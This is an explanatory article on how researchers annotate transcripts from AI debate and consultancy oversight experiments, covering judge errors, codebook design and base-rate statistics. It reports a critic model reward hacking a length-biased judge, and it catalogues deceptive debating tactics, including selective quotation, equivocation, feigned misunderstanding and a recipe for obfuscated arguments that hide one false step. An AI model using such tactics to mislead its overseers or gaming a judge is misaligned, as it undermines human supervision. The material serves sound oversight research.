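# Coding schemes and error taxonomies for annotating debate transcripts

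## Debates, judges and the transcripts they leave

A coding scheme for debate transcripts is a list of categories, with definitions and rules for applying them, that researchers use to label what happened in a recorded argument. The arguments come from experiments in AI oversight, the problem of supervising systems that know more or can do more than their supervisors. Two debaters, human or AI, argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks one. When the judge picks the wrong answer, researchers go back to the transcript to work out why. They then report the percentage of mistakes they attribute to each cause, such as a careless judge or a debater who left out the best evidence.

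### Debate and consultancy

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way to train AI systems. People can often judge what they could not do themselves, such as a robot's backflip, but some answers contain flaws too subtle for a person to find unaided. Debate adds a second system that has a reason to find those flaws, because one side's gain is the other's loss. Both systems see the question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. The judge then reads the exchange and picks a winner. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which still needs testing in each setting.

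Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who decided after each reply would have chosen Bali, then Alaska, then Bali again. For this reason, the debate ends when a debater expects that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels ready. Some later experiments dropped that rule, which made possible a kind of mistake that the original game excludes.

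In the 2018 version of debate, the debaters choose their own answers. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, a study at New York University, instead gave one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, so that they could check whether the judge found the truth. They call the debater with the correct answer honest and the other dishonest. These labels describe only the assignment, so an annotator who reads them as descriptions of conduct can mistake which debater made the accurate statements. In one of the study's debates, about a story with a Red and a Green doctor, the dishonest debater opened by telling the judge, accurately, that neither answer on offer was right. The honest debater claimed that the two doctors simply split their tasks equally, which the text contradicts.

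The comparison protocol is consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, right or wrong, while the judge asks questions and then decides. Michael and colleagues gave the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They meant the setup to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, where a model can learn to sound truthful to a person who cannot check. Consultancy also resembles everyday use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a consultancy judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, object that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse makes consultancy look artificially weak as a baseline, and in their experiments the model argues for whatever answer it produced.

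### Why the judge cannot read the story

If systems were more capable than every human, nobody could say which of their answers were right, so experimenters create a smaller gap between debaters and judge. Michael and colleagues took questions from QuALITY, a dataset for hard reading comprehension, and used science-fiction stories that averaged about 28,000 characters. Only the debaters had the story. General knowledge was little help with fiction, so the judge's opening probabilities were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, hid stories from the same dataset from judges and used language models of the GPT-4 generation as debaters. They also had judges answer without a debate, partly to detect any judge model that had been trained on the material.

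A hidden text is only one kind of advantage. A future system might see the same evidence as its supervisor and simply reason better about it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested something closer to that: Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments in front of non-expert people and weaker models, and neither side held a secret text. Elasky and colleagues showed the judge the whole programming problem or logic puzzle together with a proposed answer, and added a critic who was free to agree or disagree with it. (With no assigned sides, "honest" and "dishonest debater" don't carry over cleanly to that format.)

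The kind of gap affects how annotators label a wrong verdict. A judge who sees only what the debaters quote can't be blamed for overlooking an unquoted sentence. But when the judge has the entire problem on screen, failing to check it is a possible judge error, the category for wrong verdicts caused by something the judge did or failed to do.

### What the transcript records

The New York University transcripts are unusually detailed. The judge first writes down a probability for each answer. Both debaters then write opening speeches without seeing each other's, and after that everyone takes turns. Each speech can have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes, which the system confirms are verbatim from the story and highlights for the judge. Between rounds the judge writes questions or complaints, gives new probabilities, and either continues for another round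 at a small penalty or stops. The last probabilities are the verdict, and the participants see which answer was correct only after the judge has given them.

Michael and colleagues scored the judge with the formula

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability on the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Stopping at once on an even split scores −1. Stopping at once with 80% on the wrong answer scores log₂(0.2), or about −2.3. Next to that, 0.05 for another round is cheap; by their calculation a judge at 90% confidence comes out ahead if the extra round adds only two percentage points. Judges often stopped too soon all the same, perhaps because reading another round cost them time and effort that the formula left out.

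The running probabilities show where a judge's opinion shifted. In one debate, on why a spy named Pashkov sold weapons to some Cubans, the judge's probability for the correct answer went from 50% to 30%, then to 60% and finally to 99%. If the judge had stopped after the first round, the verdict would have been wrong.

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, a research note on experiments at the AI company Anthropic, describes a strict text match that marks a quote "unverified" whether the debater invented it or made a harmless copying error. In one sample debate, about where a character called Dan took another in a flying machine, every quote for the wrong answer, a time machine factory, was marked verified. The most telling quote for the correct answer, a prison, mentioned its barred door but was marked unverified. The mark is therefore evidence about wording and does not settle who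 was lying. A genuine sentence can still mislead when a debater cuts it off at the right place.

Other designs record less. In the basic protocol of Khan and colleagues, the debate always runs for three rounds and the judge reads it only at the end, so a tag for "judge stopped too early" could never apply. A separate interactive version lets the judge comment after each round. Carro and colleagues recorded the judge's answer and confidence before and after a debate of fixed length, which shows which judges changed their minds but not at which speech.

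### What a count of right answers leaves out

The usual measure in a debate experiment is accuracy, the share of verdicts that were correct. Two mistakes from the New York University study count equally towards it. In the first, a debate about a story called *The Avenger*, the judge put 70% on the wrong answer after a single round, remarking that there was unlikely to be any follow-up. The second was in a consultancy on the Pashkov question. The consultant gave eleven speeches, and the judge repeatedly asked for more text, and even for the evidence that an opponent would use. But the consultant never quoted the line in which Pashkov plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, which the honest debater had quoted in the debate on the same question. Requiring a second round might have helped the first judge but not the second, who needed an opposing debater.

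A debate can go wrong because the honest debater had the winning passage and didn't use it, in which case the remedy is a stronger debater. It can also go wrong because the question is faulty. In the Red and Green doctor debate, both answers were wrong, since the story gives the two specialties as medicine and surgery. The judge reported being deeply confused but leaned 60% towards the answer that the dataset marked as correct, so the transcript counts as a success. Training judges doesn't fix a faulty question, so someone has to remove it.

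Accuracy can also overstate the skill of a judge who tends to give the same verdict. If 70% of proposed answers are right, a judge who approves everything scores 70%. For this reason, Elasky and colleagues did not use accuracy as their main measure and instead averaged separate scores for correct and incorrect verdicts. This measure did not explain why adding a critic failed to help in two of their five pairings of debater and judge, so they reviewed the transcripts. Once a critic had spoken, the judges checked the proposed answer for themselves much less often and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise. The finding is useful but confounded, because in the same two pairings the critic was also no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

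A change in accuracy is also a net figure. Carro and colleagues found that human judges went from 41.3% correct before a debate to 57.6% after it. That gain is the share of judges who switched to the right answer minus the share who switched away from it, and the transcripts for the two groups should be read separately.

Knowing why a judge reached its verdicts matters most when those verdicts are used for training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on the verdicts of a weaker judge model, with one copy proposing solutions to mathematics problems and another criticising them. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's speeches grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but made it somewhat harder for the critic to explain a real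 flaw clearly. The win rate showed that there was a problem, but choosing a word limit as the fix required knowing that the judge favoured length.

### Coding a debate

In social science, coding means attaching tags to pieces of text, where a tag is one category applied to one piece. The codebook defines the categories, giving each a name, a definition, examples, and rules for doubtful cases. Most of the work goes into the doubtful cases, as even the tiny invented debate below shows.

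> In this invented example, two debaters argue over why Mara, a lighthouse keeper in a story, put out the lamp on the night of the storm. Answer A, the correct one, is that she wanted to hide the harbour from raiders. Answer B is that she had run out of oil. The judge, who has not read the story, begins at 50% for each. The debater for A writes that Mara feared the raiders and gives a verified quote: "Three black sails stood off the point." The debater for B gives another: "There was hardly a drop of oil left in the can." Neither debater quotes the story's next sentence, "So she filled the lamp from the barrel." The judge replies that an empty can explains a dark lamp better than sails do, puts 80% on B, and ends the debate after one round.

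The verdict is wrong, and at least three tags fit. One is *judge ended too early*, because another round would have given the debater for A a chance to bring up the barrel. Another is *honest debater left out key evidence*, since that debater had the whole story and never mentioned the refill. The third is *selective quotation*, because the dishonest debater ended the quotation just before the sentence that ruins the argument. This third tag is a tactic, a category that describes what a debater did to persuade the judge. Changing any one of the three might well have led to the right verdict, so an annotator cannot tell from the transcript alone which was "the" cause.

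A codebook that allows only one tag per debate needs a tie-break rule, which determines who is blamed for the mistake. The tag goes to the judge if the rule favours the last person who could have prevented the mistake, and to the dishonest debater if it favours whoever misled the judge. Multiple tagging avoids this choice by allowing every tag that applies. Michael and colleagues used this method, and their published percentages imply an average of slightly more than two tags per debate that the judge got wrong. The percentages therefore add up to far more than 100, and the most common tag may occur in fewer than half of the debates.

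The honest debater's tag is open to dispute. Both debaters wrote their opening speeches without seeing each other's, so the debater for A had not yet seen the argument about the oil. One reasonable codebook would still count the failure to forestall it as an error, because the barrel was in the story. Another would not apply the tag until a second speech, so this debate would not receive it.

Annotators also have to agree on the unit, the stretch of text that receives a tag. It may be a span of a few words, a speech, or the whole debate. The tag for selective quotation fits on a span, here the sentence about the can, while the tag for ending too early applies to the whole debate. The missing evidence has no words to highlight, and only an annotator who has read the story would notice it. The unit also changes the totals. A dishonest debater who repeats the same clipped quote in three speeches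 gets three tags if the unit is the speech and one if it is the debate.

In deductive coding, researchers choose their categories before they read the transcripts. Someone who starts from the claim that lies are easy to refute might decide in advance to look for lies that went unanswered. In inductive coding, researchers read first, note what seems to have gone wrong, and group similar notes into categories. The feedback forms in the New York University study can be used for either approach. After learning the correct answer, participants rated fixed items from 1 to 5, such as how well each debater engaged with the other's arguments, and judges also explained in their own words why they had got the answer right or wrong.

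Deductive categories are easier to compare across studies, but an annotator may force an unforeseen mistake into the closest category. Inductive categories fit the transcripts they came from, sometimes too closely. If researchers derive a list from a few dozen wrong verdicts and then count its categories in those same verdicts, the list is bound to cover them well, so new transcripts are a harder test.

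## How the tactics of dishonest debaters are labelled

A coding scheme can classify the causes of wrong verdicts (an error scheme) or the ways debaters try to persuade the judge (a tactic scheme). An error scheme applies only to wrong verdicts. To find the causes of their human judges' mistakes, Khan and colleagues tagged the 161 wrong verdicts out of 953. A tactic scheme has to cover all 953, because a debater can clip a quotation and still lose. In the lighthouse debate, the quotation about the empty can leaves out the next sentence, which mentions the barrel, and a tactic scheme should label that omission whether or not it misleads the judge.

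Annotators using the two kinds of scheme can also blame different participants for the same event. Khan and colleagues' most common tag for consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, used on 74% of them, was that the judge could not extract key evidence from the consultant. They listed this as a judge error. Under a tactic scheme, the tag would go to the consultant, because by their description it quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided the ones that would have disproved it. Their list had categories for mistakes by the judge and by the side with the correct answer, but none for what the side with the wrong answer did to win.

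Annotators should tag the tactics of both debaters, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a tactic is typical of dishonest debaters or just of people trying to win. In the Red and Green doctor debate, for example, the honest debater made a claim that the story contradicts, which an annotator who examined only the dishonest side would miss.

### What the annotator has to know

Surface labels mark tactics that an annotator can identify from the transcript alone, without having read the story or knowing the right answer. Examples are citing an expert (an appeal to authority) and calling the opponent a liar (an attack on the opponent).

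*SAD* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses only surface labels. Its material is 722,812 posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people dispute a stated opinion, and its five strategies are question, causality, example, analogy and statement. Annotators with debating experience decided separately for each strategy whether an argument used it. Nobody had to check whether an example was real, which helps make annotation on this scale possible but also means that an invented example gets the same tag as a genuine one. Surface labels are not always obvious, either. When three examiners rechecked a sample of 200 arguments, all three accepted 95% of the "statement" labels but only 78% of the "analogy" labels.

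Annotators can't identify selective quotation and false claims from the transcript alone, because they look just like fair quotation and true claims. The annotator needs the source, or at least the truth about the disputed point. For the New York University debates, that means reading the whole story, and for a science question it means having the expertise that the judge lacked. A study that uses only surface labels will tend to find tactics that the judge could also have noticed, and to miss those that worked because the judge could not see them.

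Lying is even harder to label because it depends on what the debater believed. A debater who wrongly writes that Mara had no oil left may be lying or may have misread the text. Researchers can ask a human debater what they believed. Khan and colleagues gave their model debaters a scratchpad hidden from the other participants, and an annotator could look there for signs of intent, though a model might mislead without writing down a plan. Most codebooks would do better to tag the statement as a "false claim" without labelling the motive.

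A debate's format can let annotators assign a label from the transcript alone that would otherwise depend on knowing the truth. For example, if the system marks each quotation as verified or unverified, an annotator can tag "used an unverified quote" without checking the story.

### Tactics seen in debates between people

*Writeup*, a 2020 account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of experiments at OpenAI, describes debates between people on short, tricky physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The researchers wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Early free-text debates fell short of that accuracy even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour. The researchers had no codebook. They ran debates, noticed how the dishonest debater avoided defeat,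 and changed the rules to prevent it, so their list of tactics came from fixing the rules and doesn't include how often each tactic occurred.

The most common problem in the free-text debates was evasion. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or complained that they were too vague to answer. In one exchange about a floating iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant, then added a question of their own. According to Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater was pretending not to understand in order to gain time and take control of the debate. Most of their testing was internal, so they were well placed to know. An outside annotator sees only a request for clarification, which an honest debater might make in the same words. The annotator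 can safely label this "answered a question with a question", but not "feigned misunderstanding", particularly if they already know which debater had the wrong answer.

Another tactic was to set up the problem in the wrong way and then fill in the steps with true statements, which led to the wrong answer within that framework. The honest debater then had to attack someone else's argument instead of building one, and Barnes and colleagues thought this went worse than the reverse. An annotator who checks claims one at a time finds nothing to tag, so this label has to apply to a whole speech or a whole debate.

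Equivocation, the use of one expression in two senses, was the tactic that Barnes and colleagues analysed most closely. Suppose a debater argues:

1. X is true.
2. X implies Y.
3. Therefore Y.

A debater equivocates by arguing from X to Y when X has two readings, one that is true but doesn't imply Y and one that implies Y but is false. If the opponent disputes X, the debater adopts the first reading, and if the opponent disputes that X implies Y, the debater adopts the second. In the iceberg debates, one debater argued that once the air had escaped, the iceberg would sink lower and displace more water, so the tub would overflow. "The iceberg" could mean the ice together with its air, whose displacement doesn't change, or only the ice left behind, whose displacement does. The debater's statements aren't equivocal individually, so an annotator has to compare what the debater meant in one speech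 with what the same debater defended in another. Annotators can't record the shift if the codebook has them tag each speech in isolation.

To stop this, Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination. The opponent questions a copy of the debater from when they first made the claim, before they knew which step would be attacked, and can show the judge the answer. People can't be copied, so for them the researchers proposed substitutes, such as a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate. Cross-examination also helps the annotator, because a contradiction between two quoted answers is visible in the transcript.

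A dishonest debater could also offer an argument too big for either side to understand, with a small flaw somewhere inside it. Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, the argument stood if the opponent couldn't point to the flaw, a problem they were still working on when they published. Later work found such arguments, now called obfuscated arguments, for every physics question in the set.

A simplified case involves RSA-2048, a huge number that mathematicians know is not prime, although nobody has published its factors. To argue that it is prime, the dishonest debater picks some middling number and claims both that RSA-2048 has no factor below it and that it has none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which without factoring RSA-2048.

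Logic supplies a general recipe. To defend a false claim P, the debater picks an unrelated statement Q that is about as likely to be true as false, and offers two steps:

1. Q implies P.
2. If Q implies P, then P.

"Implies" is used here in the logician's sense, in which an implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Together the two steps imply P. Since P is false, exactly one step is false, which is step 1 if Q is true and step 2 if Q is false. An opponent who knows nothing about Q can only guess which step is false. The debater can then defend each step in the same way with a new Q. A true step splits into two true steps, and a false step splits into one true step and one false step, so after ten rounds there are 1,024 steps, of which only one is false.

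An annotator who knows that an answer is wrong can infer that the argument for it has a flaw but, like the honest debater, may not be able to locate it. Length is a poor sign of dishonesty, because an honest argument on a hard question may be just as long. A cautious codebook would therefore define its tag by something annotators can observe, such as "opponent says the argument must be flawed but cannot say where", even though honest arguments will sometimes get the tag.

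None of these tactics involves quotation. Barnes and colleagues tried debates about a text that the judge could see only in limited quotes, but they settled on physics, partly because its concepts are unfamiliar and confusing to judges. An annotator who applied their list to the lighthouse debate would find no evasion or shift of meaning. The nearest match for the quotation about the can is a true claim in a misleading framework. That description is correct, but it doesn't distinguish a debater who cut the text at a convenient point from one who quoted it in full and drew a bad inference.

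### Tactics derived from deception theory

Researchers can also derive the tactics from a theory of deception before reading any transcript. *AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for Avalon, a party game in which two secretly "Evil" players try to sabotage a group's missions while three "Good" players try to identify them. Its taxonomy sorts 37 tactics into a grid. The four rows describe how a speaker treats information: sharing it openly, shaping it by omission or emphasis, speaking without caring what is true, or knowingly asserting something false. The four columns describe the speaker's social goal: cooperating, defending oneself, exploiting a situation, or undermining someone else.

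The sources are mostly theories from communication research. Information Manipulation Theory 2 and philosophical work on deceptive speech supplied the rows, while Interpersonal Deception Theory and Truth-Default Theory supplied the columns. These are some of the definitions, slightly shortened:

| Tactic | Place in the grid | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful misdirection | open information, undermining others | giving accurate details that distract from the relevant truth |
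| Half-truths | omission or emphasis, self-defence | mixing true information with key omissions |
| Cherry-picking | omission or emphasis, exploiting a situation | presenting only favourable evidence |
| Strategic omission | omission or emphasis, undermining others | arranging a true account so that what is missing leads to a false conclusion |
| Strategic fabrication | known falsehood, exploiting a situation | inventing plausible details in order to deceive |
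| Hard lying | known falsehood, undermining others | asserting the opposite of the known truth |

The clipped quotation about the can fits the definitions of half-truths, cherry-picking and strategic omission about equally well. The grid separates them by the speaker's goal, which makes some sense in a five-player game, where a player may protect themselves at one moment and frame a neighbour the next. In a debate, only one of the two sides can win, so whatever helps one debater's answer hurts the other's. Exploiting a situation therefore also undermines the opponent, and an annotator would have to choose between the columns almost at random.

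The rows aren't strictly separate either. Saad and colleagues place deflection, or shifting suspicion onto another player, among the known falsehoods, although their definition allows a speaker to deflect with partial truths.

A bigger difficulty for anyone reusing the scheme is that, for 3,900 of the 4,000 tagged utterances, the pipeline chose a tactic first and a language model then wrote dialogue to match it. The player's secret role limited which tactics could be chosen. Good players could use 19 and Evil players 27, with only the nine defensive ones common to both. "Honest mistake" was open only to Good players and "hard lying" only to Evil ones, so the same false sentence could get either label depending on who spoke it. In a debate experiment, that rule would label debaters dishonest just because they had been assigned the wrong answer.

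Saad and colleagues checked whether the dialogue matched the intended tactic. In the first round of the game, a judge model passed 78% of GPT-5.2's drafts on that criterion but only 45% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The pipeline then selected, corrected or rewrote drafts until they passed. But the judge model was given the intended label, and confirming that a sentence is a fair example of cherry-picking is much easier than identifying the tactic from 37 options. Misframing (putting accurate information in a misleading context) occurs 337 times and hard lying 22 times, but these frequencies mainly reflect which tactics the pipeline assigned.

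The grid's strategic fabrication label does not separate an invented quotation, which the verification system would flag, from an invented explanation of a genuine quotation, which the system would let through. This distinction is very important for debates with verified quotes. Avalon has no text to quote from, so its taxonomy did not need to make it.

### Argumentation schemes and fallacies

The study of argument is an older source of labels. An argumentation scheme is a common pattern of reasoning together with critical questions for testing it. For instance, the argument from expert opinion concludes that A is plausibly true because an expert in the field asserts it. One critical question is whether the person's expertise covers A. On this approach, a fallacy is often an ordinary scheme that someone has used badly.

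In *R-Debater*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied such labels to debate speeches to build a system that writes new ones. A language model assigned each speech one or more of seven schemes from the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton and colleagues: example, expert opinion, positive consequence, negative consequence, cause, analogy and values. It then graded each use as poor, general, good or excellent. In a separate step, a model rewrote the opponent's claims in a form such as "A causes B", joined them into a chain of reasoning, and searched the chain for contradictions, unsupported assumptions, circular reasoning (assuming the conclusion to be proved) and overgeneralisation (drawing a broad rule from too few cases).

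Li and colleagues wanted material for rebuttals, so their system looked for flaws only in the opposing side's arguments. A study of tactics would have to search both sides' arguments and fix the standard of reasoning in advance. In the debate system described in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026), the user chooses which of eight logic systems a model uses to score the arguments, and the choice materially affects the outcome. If annotators are asked to label arguments "fallacious" without a stated standard, each of them has to choose one.

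Even with a settled standard and annotators who agree, these labels do little to distinguish the wrong argument from the right one in the lighthouse debate. Both debaters argue from cause, one explaining the dark lamp by an empty oil can and the other by fear of raiders, so both get the same scheme tag. A strict annotator might add "unsupported assumption" to the argument about oil, since the can may not have been Mara's only supply. But the argument about raiders would get the same tag, because it assumes that the black sails belonged to them. The wrong argument is reasonable in form but reaches the wrong conclusion because of a fact that nobody mentioned. Fallacy lists work much better for debates where both sides share the evidence and disagree about what follows from it than for debates about a hidden text.

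### Counting fake quotes by rule

A few tactics can be labelled without an annotator. Khan and colleagues, for example, used a rule to count fake quotes. They normalised each quotation and the story to remove trivial differences in form, then compared their n-grams (runs of n consecutive words). They counted a quotation as fake if it was longer than seven words and its n-gram similarity to the story was zero.

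This test is more lenient than the exact match required for the verified mark. If the debater for B had quoted "There was hardly any oil left in the can", where the story has "hardly a drop of oil", the quotation would be unverified. It would probably not count as fake, though, because it shares the run "oil left in the can" with the story. A quotation about Mara pouring her oil into the sea would count as fake, because the story contains nothing like it. The minimum length exempts short quotations, in which one slip can remove every match. However, a debater can escape the count by inventing a quotation of only six words, or by adding an invented ending to a genuine phrase.

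Among the debaters they compared, GPT-4-Turbo used fewer fake quotes than Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Weaker debaters in general had more fake or poorly matching quotations, and they repeated quotations more often, which a rule can count as well. All this makes fake quotes look more like a sign of poor skill than a favourite device of capable liars. (These are models of 2023, so the rates themselves are history.)

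Khan and colleagues found that their model judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, even after being told not to. Quotations were still safer than arguments. With GPT-4-Turbo as debater and judge, accuracy was much higher when debaters could submit only quotations than when they could add arguments, and it was lower when they could submit only arguments. Much of the dishonest side's persuasive power therefore seems to come from the sentences around a quotation, which text matching can't check.

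### A codebook entry for selective quotation

A selective quotation is genuine, so neither the verified mark nor the fake-quote rule can detect it. The tag for it is also easy to define too broadly. Every debater leaves out evidence for the other side, and one defending a wrong answer about a story can hardly avoid it. If the tag covered every omission, nearly every dishonest debater would receive it whether they won or lost, so it would not help explain why some of them win.

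The illustrative entry below therefore covers only omissions close to the quoted words. The limit of three sentences is arbitrary, but two annotators can check it in the same way. Omitted contrary evidence from further away gets a separate tag, "withheld evidence". The consultant who never quoted the line about Pashkov planting the invoice would get that tag, unless the line was close to something they did quote.

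| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Tag | Selective quotation |
| Unit | One quotation. If a debater repeats it in a later speech, count it once. |
| Materials | The transcript and the full source text. Read at least three sentences on either side of every quotation. |
| Definition | A debater uses a genuine quotation to support a claim and leaves out nearby text that would remove or reverse that support. |
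| Apply when | The omitted text lies within three sentences of the quotation, and a reader who saw both would no longer accept the quotation as support for the claim. Apply the tag to either debater, whatever the verdict, even if the opponent later supplies the missing text. Example: the debater for B quotes "There was hardly a drop of oil left in the can" as proof that Mara had run out, and omits the next sentence, "So she filled the lamp from the barrel." |
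| Do not apply when | The wording is invented or altered (use "fake quote" or "misquotation"). The debater reports the missing text in their own words in the same speech. The debater quotes the whole passage but misreads it (use "misinterpretation"). The contrary evidence lies further away (use "withheld evidence"). The omitted text favours the other answer but leaves the quotation's support for the claim intact. |
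| Borderline case | Suppose the sentence after the one about the can were "The barrel stood behind the door." A reader might guess that the barrel held oil, but the sentence doesn't establish it, and the quotation still gives some support to the claim that Mara had run out. Do not apply the tag. If a later page reveals that the barrel was full, use "withheld evidence" for that page. |

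## Which transcripts are annotated and what the sample can show

The codebook entry for selective quotation applies to every debate, whatever the verdict. Published error analyses have covered fewer debates. Khan and colleagues and Michael and colleagues both tagged only the debates and consultancies that judges got wrong. The percentages in Michael and colleagues' analysis are consistent with 24 wrong verdicts in 154 debates between people.

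Annotating only the debates that judges got wrong saves a lot of reading, but it limits what the percentages mean. In the New York University study, judges ended the debate too early, after a single round, in 25% of those debates. A researcher deciding whether to require a second round needs to know whether debates that stop after one round go wrong more often than longer ones. That requires counting the judges who stopped after one round and were right, too.

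Judges also make mistakes in debates they decide correctly. In the debate about Pashkov's arms sale, the judge complained after the opening speeches that the honest debater's evidence never mentioned arms. The honest debater had quoted a line about a cache of small arms, and a round later the judge apologised for missing it. An annotator could reasonably tag this as inattention. But the verdict was correct, so an analysis of only wrong verdicts leaves the debate out.

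### Comparing wrong verdicts with right ones

If annotators tag correct verdicts as well, they can calculate a ratio:

P(tag | wrong) / P(tag | right)

The ratio's numerator is the share of wrong-verdict transcripts that carry the tag, and its denominator is the base rate, the share of correct-verdict transcripts that carry it. If the ratio is above 1, debates with the tag go wrong more often than debates without it. If it is 1, the tag is unrelated to whether the verdict was wrong, however common it is among the wrong verdicts. If it is below 1, the tag is more common in debates with correct verdicts than in those with wrong ones.

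For debates that ended after one round, the numerator is 6 out of 24, or 25%. Michael and colleagues' error table, which lists how often each tag occurs among the wrong verdicts, has no matching count for the 130 correct ones, so the two counts below are hypothetical.

| | If 13 correct debates ended after one round | If 32 did |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong debates that ended after one round | 25% | 25% |
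| Share of correct debates that ended after one round | 10% | 25% |
| Ratio | 2.5 | about 1 |
| Error rate when the debate ended after one round | 6 of 19 (32%) | 6 of 38 (16%) |
| Error rate when it went on longer | 18 of 135 (13%) | 18 of 116 (16%) |

The error table would look the same whether there were 13 such debates or 32. Stopping after one round is a warning sign if there were 13, but if there were 32, judges simply do it about a quarter of the time.

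Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) have released the study's data, which should allow an actual count. The published averages narrow the range a little, but both hypothetical counts remain possible. Debates between people lasted 2.7 rounds on average, with a spread of 1.1. If that spread is a standard deviation, then by Cantelli's inequality at most about 30% of the debates lasted only one round. That would be about 45 debates, 39 of them with correct verdicts, so the ratio can't be much below 0.8.

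The published figures allow a rough comparison for another tag. Michael and colleagues tagged 13% of the wrong debates as having a bad question, meaning one with a false presupposition or a marked answer that is plainly wrong. After each debate, debaters also rated whether the marked answer was correct, from 1 (wrong) to 5 (right), with 3 meaning disputable. About 3% of ratings were a 1 or 2, and another 10% were a 3. If only ratings of 1 or 2 count as bad questions, bad questions are about four times as common in wrong debates as in debates generally. If disputable answers count too, bad questions are equally common in both. Such a ratio means little unless both figures use the same definition of a bad question. The comparison is also loose because researchers assigned the tag and debaters gave the ratings.

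Some error categories need rewording before annotators can apply them to correct verdicts. Michael and colleagues' tag "misled by intuition", for example, implies that the judge went wrong, so a neutral version might be "judge relies on an assumption about the story that neither debater has supported". Similarly, "ended after one round" is better than "ended prematurely" because it is a plain count, which annotators can record without being tempted to look at the outcome. Ideally the annotator doesn't know the verdict, so whoever prepares the transcripts should cut the judge's last message and shuffle the right and wrong cases together. A random sample of the correct debates is enough to estimate the base rate.

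How often a tag appears also depends on which transcripts it could apply to. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of wrong consultancies (13 out of 25), the judge failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The tag could not apply to some of those 25, because their consultant was honest. About half of the 96 consultancies between people had a dishonest consultant, who deceived the judge 40% of the time, which makes roughly 19 wrong verdicts. The tag therefore applies to about 68% of the wrong verdicts that involved a dishonest consultant.

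Even a ratio well above 1 wouldn't prove that stopping early causes mistakes, because judges choose when to stop. They may stop soonest when a wrong answer looks obviously right, and another round might not have changed their minds. But easy questions may end both quickly and correctly, which would hide any harm that early stopping does elsewhere. An experiment that fixes the number of rounds avoids this problem. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a Google DeepMind study, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) cut debates between AI models from three rounds to one and found no significant effect on accuracy. Their judges were models that read a finished transcript, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a human judge who wanted to stop had to continue.

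### How the task shapes the causes

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got wrong. Half came from ProntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles. Each puzzle states some facts and rules, such as "Fae is a cat", and asks what follows from them. The other half came from TruthfulQA, whose authors wrote questions that tend to draw out common falsehoods. Neither task has a hidden text. Kenton and colleagues gave each wrong verdict one main cause:

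| Cause of the wrong verdict | ProntoQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge made a logical error | 11 | 1 |
| Honest debater argued poorly | 1 | 2 |
| Question was ambiguous | 0 | 6 |
| Judge was inattentive | 0 | 2 |
| Judge needed outside information | 0 | 1 |

The ProntoQA result depends a lot on how the researchers built the task. They made each wrong answer by negating the statements in the correct chain of reasoning, changing "is" to "is not" and vice versa. The judge has all the facts and rules, so most of its possible errors are in the logic. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly, so the judge needed to reason better, and better debaters would probably not have helped much.

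On TruthfulQA, the dishonest debater won half of the 12 debates by interpreting an ambiguous question to suit the wrong answer. A judge who reasoned perfectly could still decide those debates wrongly. The sensible remedy is to rewrite the questions or have the debaters agree on an interpretation before they argue.

Pooling the two tasks would attribute 12 of the 24 errors, or 50%, to the judge's logic, but that figure depends on taking 12 transcripts from each task. At the same rates, 18 transcripts from ProntoQA and 6 from TruthfulQA would give about 71%, and reversing the proportions would give about 29%. The claim that half of judge errors are logical would therefore reflect the selection of transcripts more than debate itself. The errors also differ in the New York University debates, where the judge can't see the story. The most common tag there, on 46% of wrong debates, was that the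 honest debater failed to use important evidence, a category that is of little use when everyone has the same facts.

By default, Kenton and colleagues told the judge model to state only its answer, "1" or "2". The annotator therefore has to infer a logical error from the argument that the judge should have accepted. This inference is fairly safe for a short logic puzzle but much weaker for TruthfulQA, where a judge that ignored part of the question and one that misread it would leave identical records.

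### Verdicts that changed

On tasks without a hidden text, Gemini 1.5 Pro was less accurate when it judged debates than when it answered the questions itself. Some of the 24 wrong verdicts may therefore be mistakes that the debate introduced, and others may be mistakes that the model would have made anyway. Researchers can't tell these apart from the transcripts alone. They need paired sampling, in which they get a second verdict on the same case under different conditions and read the cases where the two verdicts differ.

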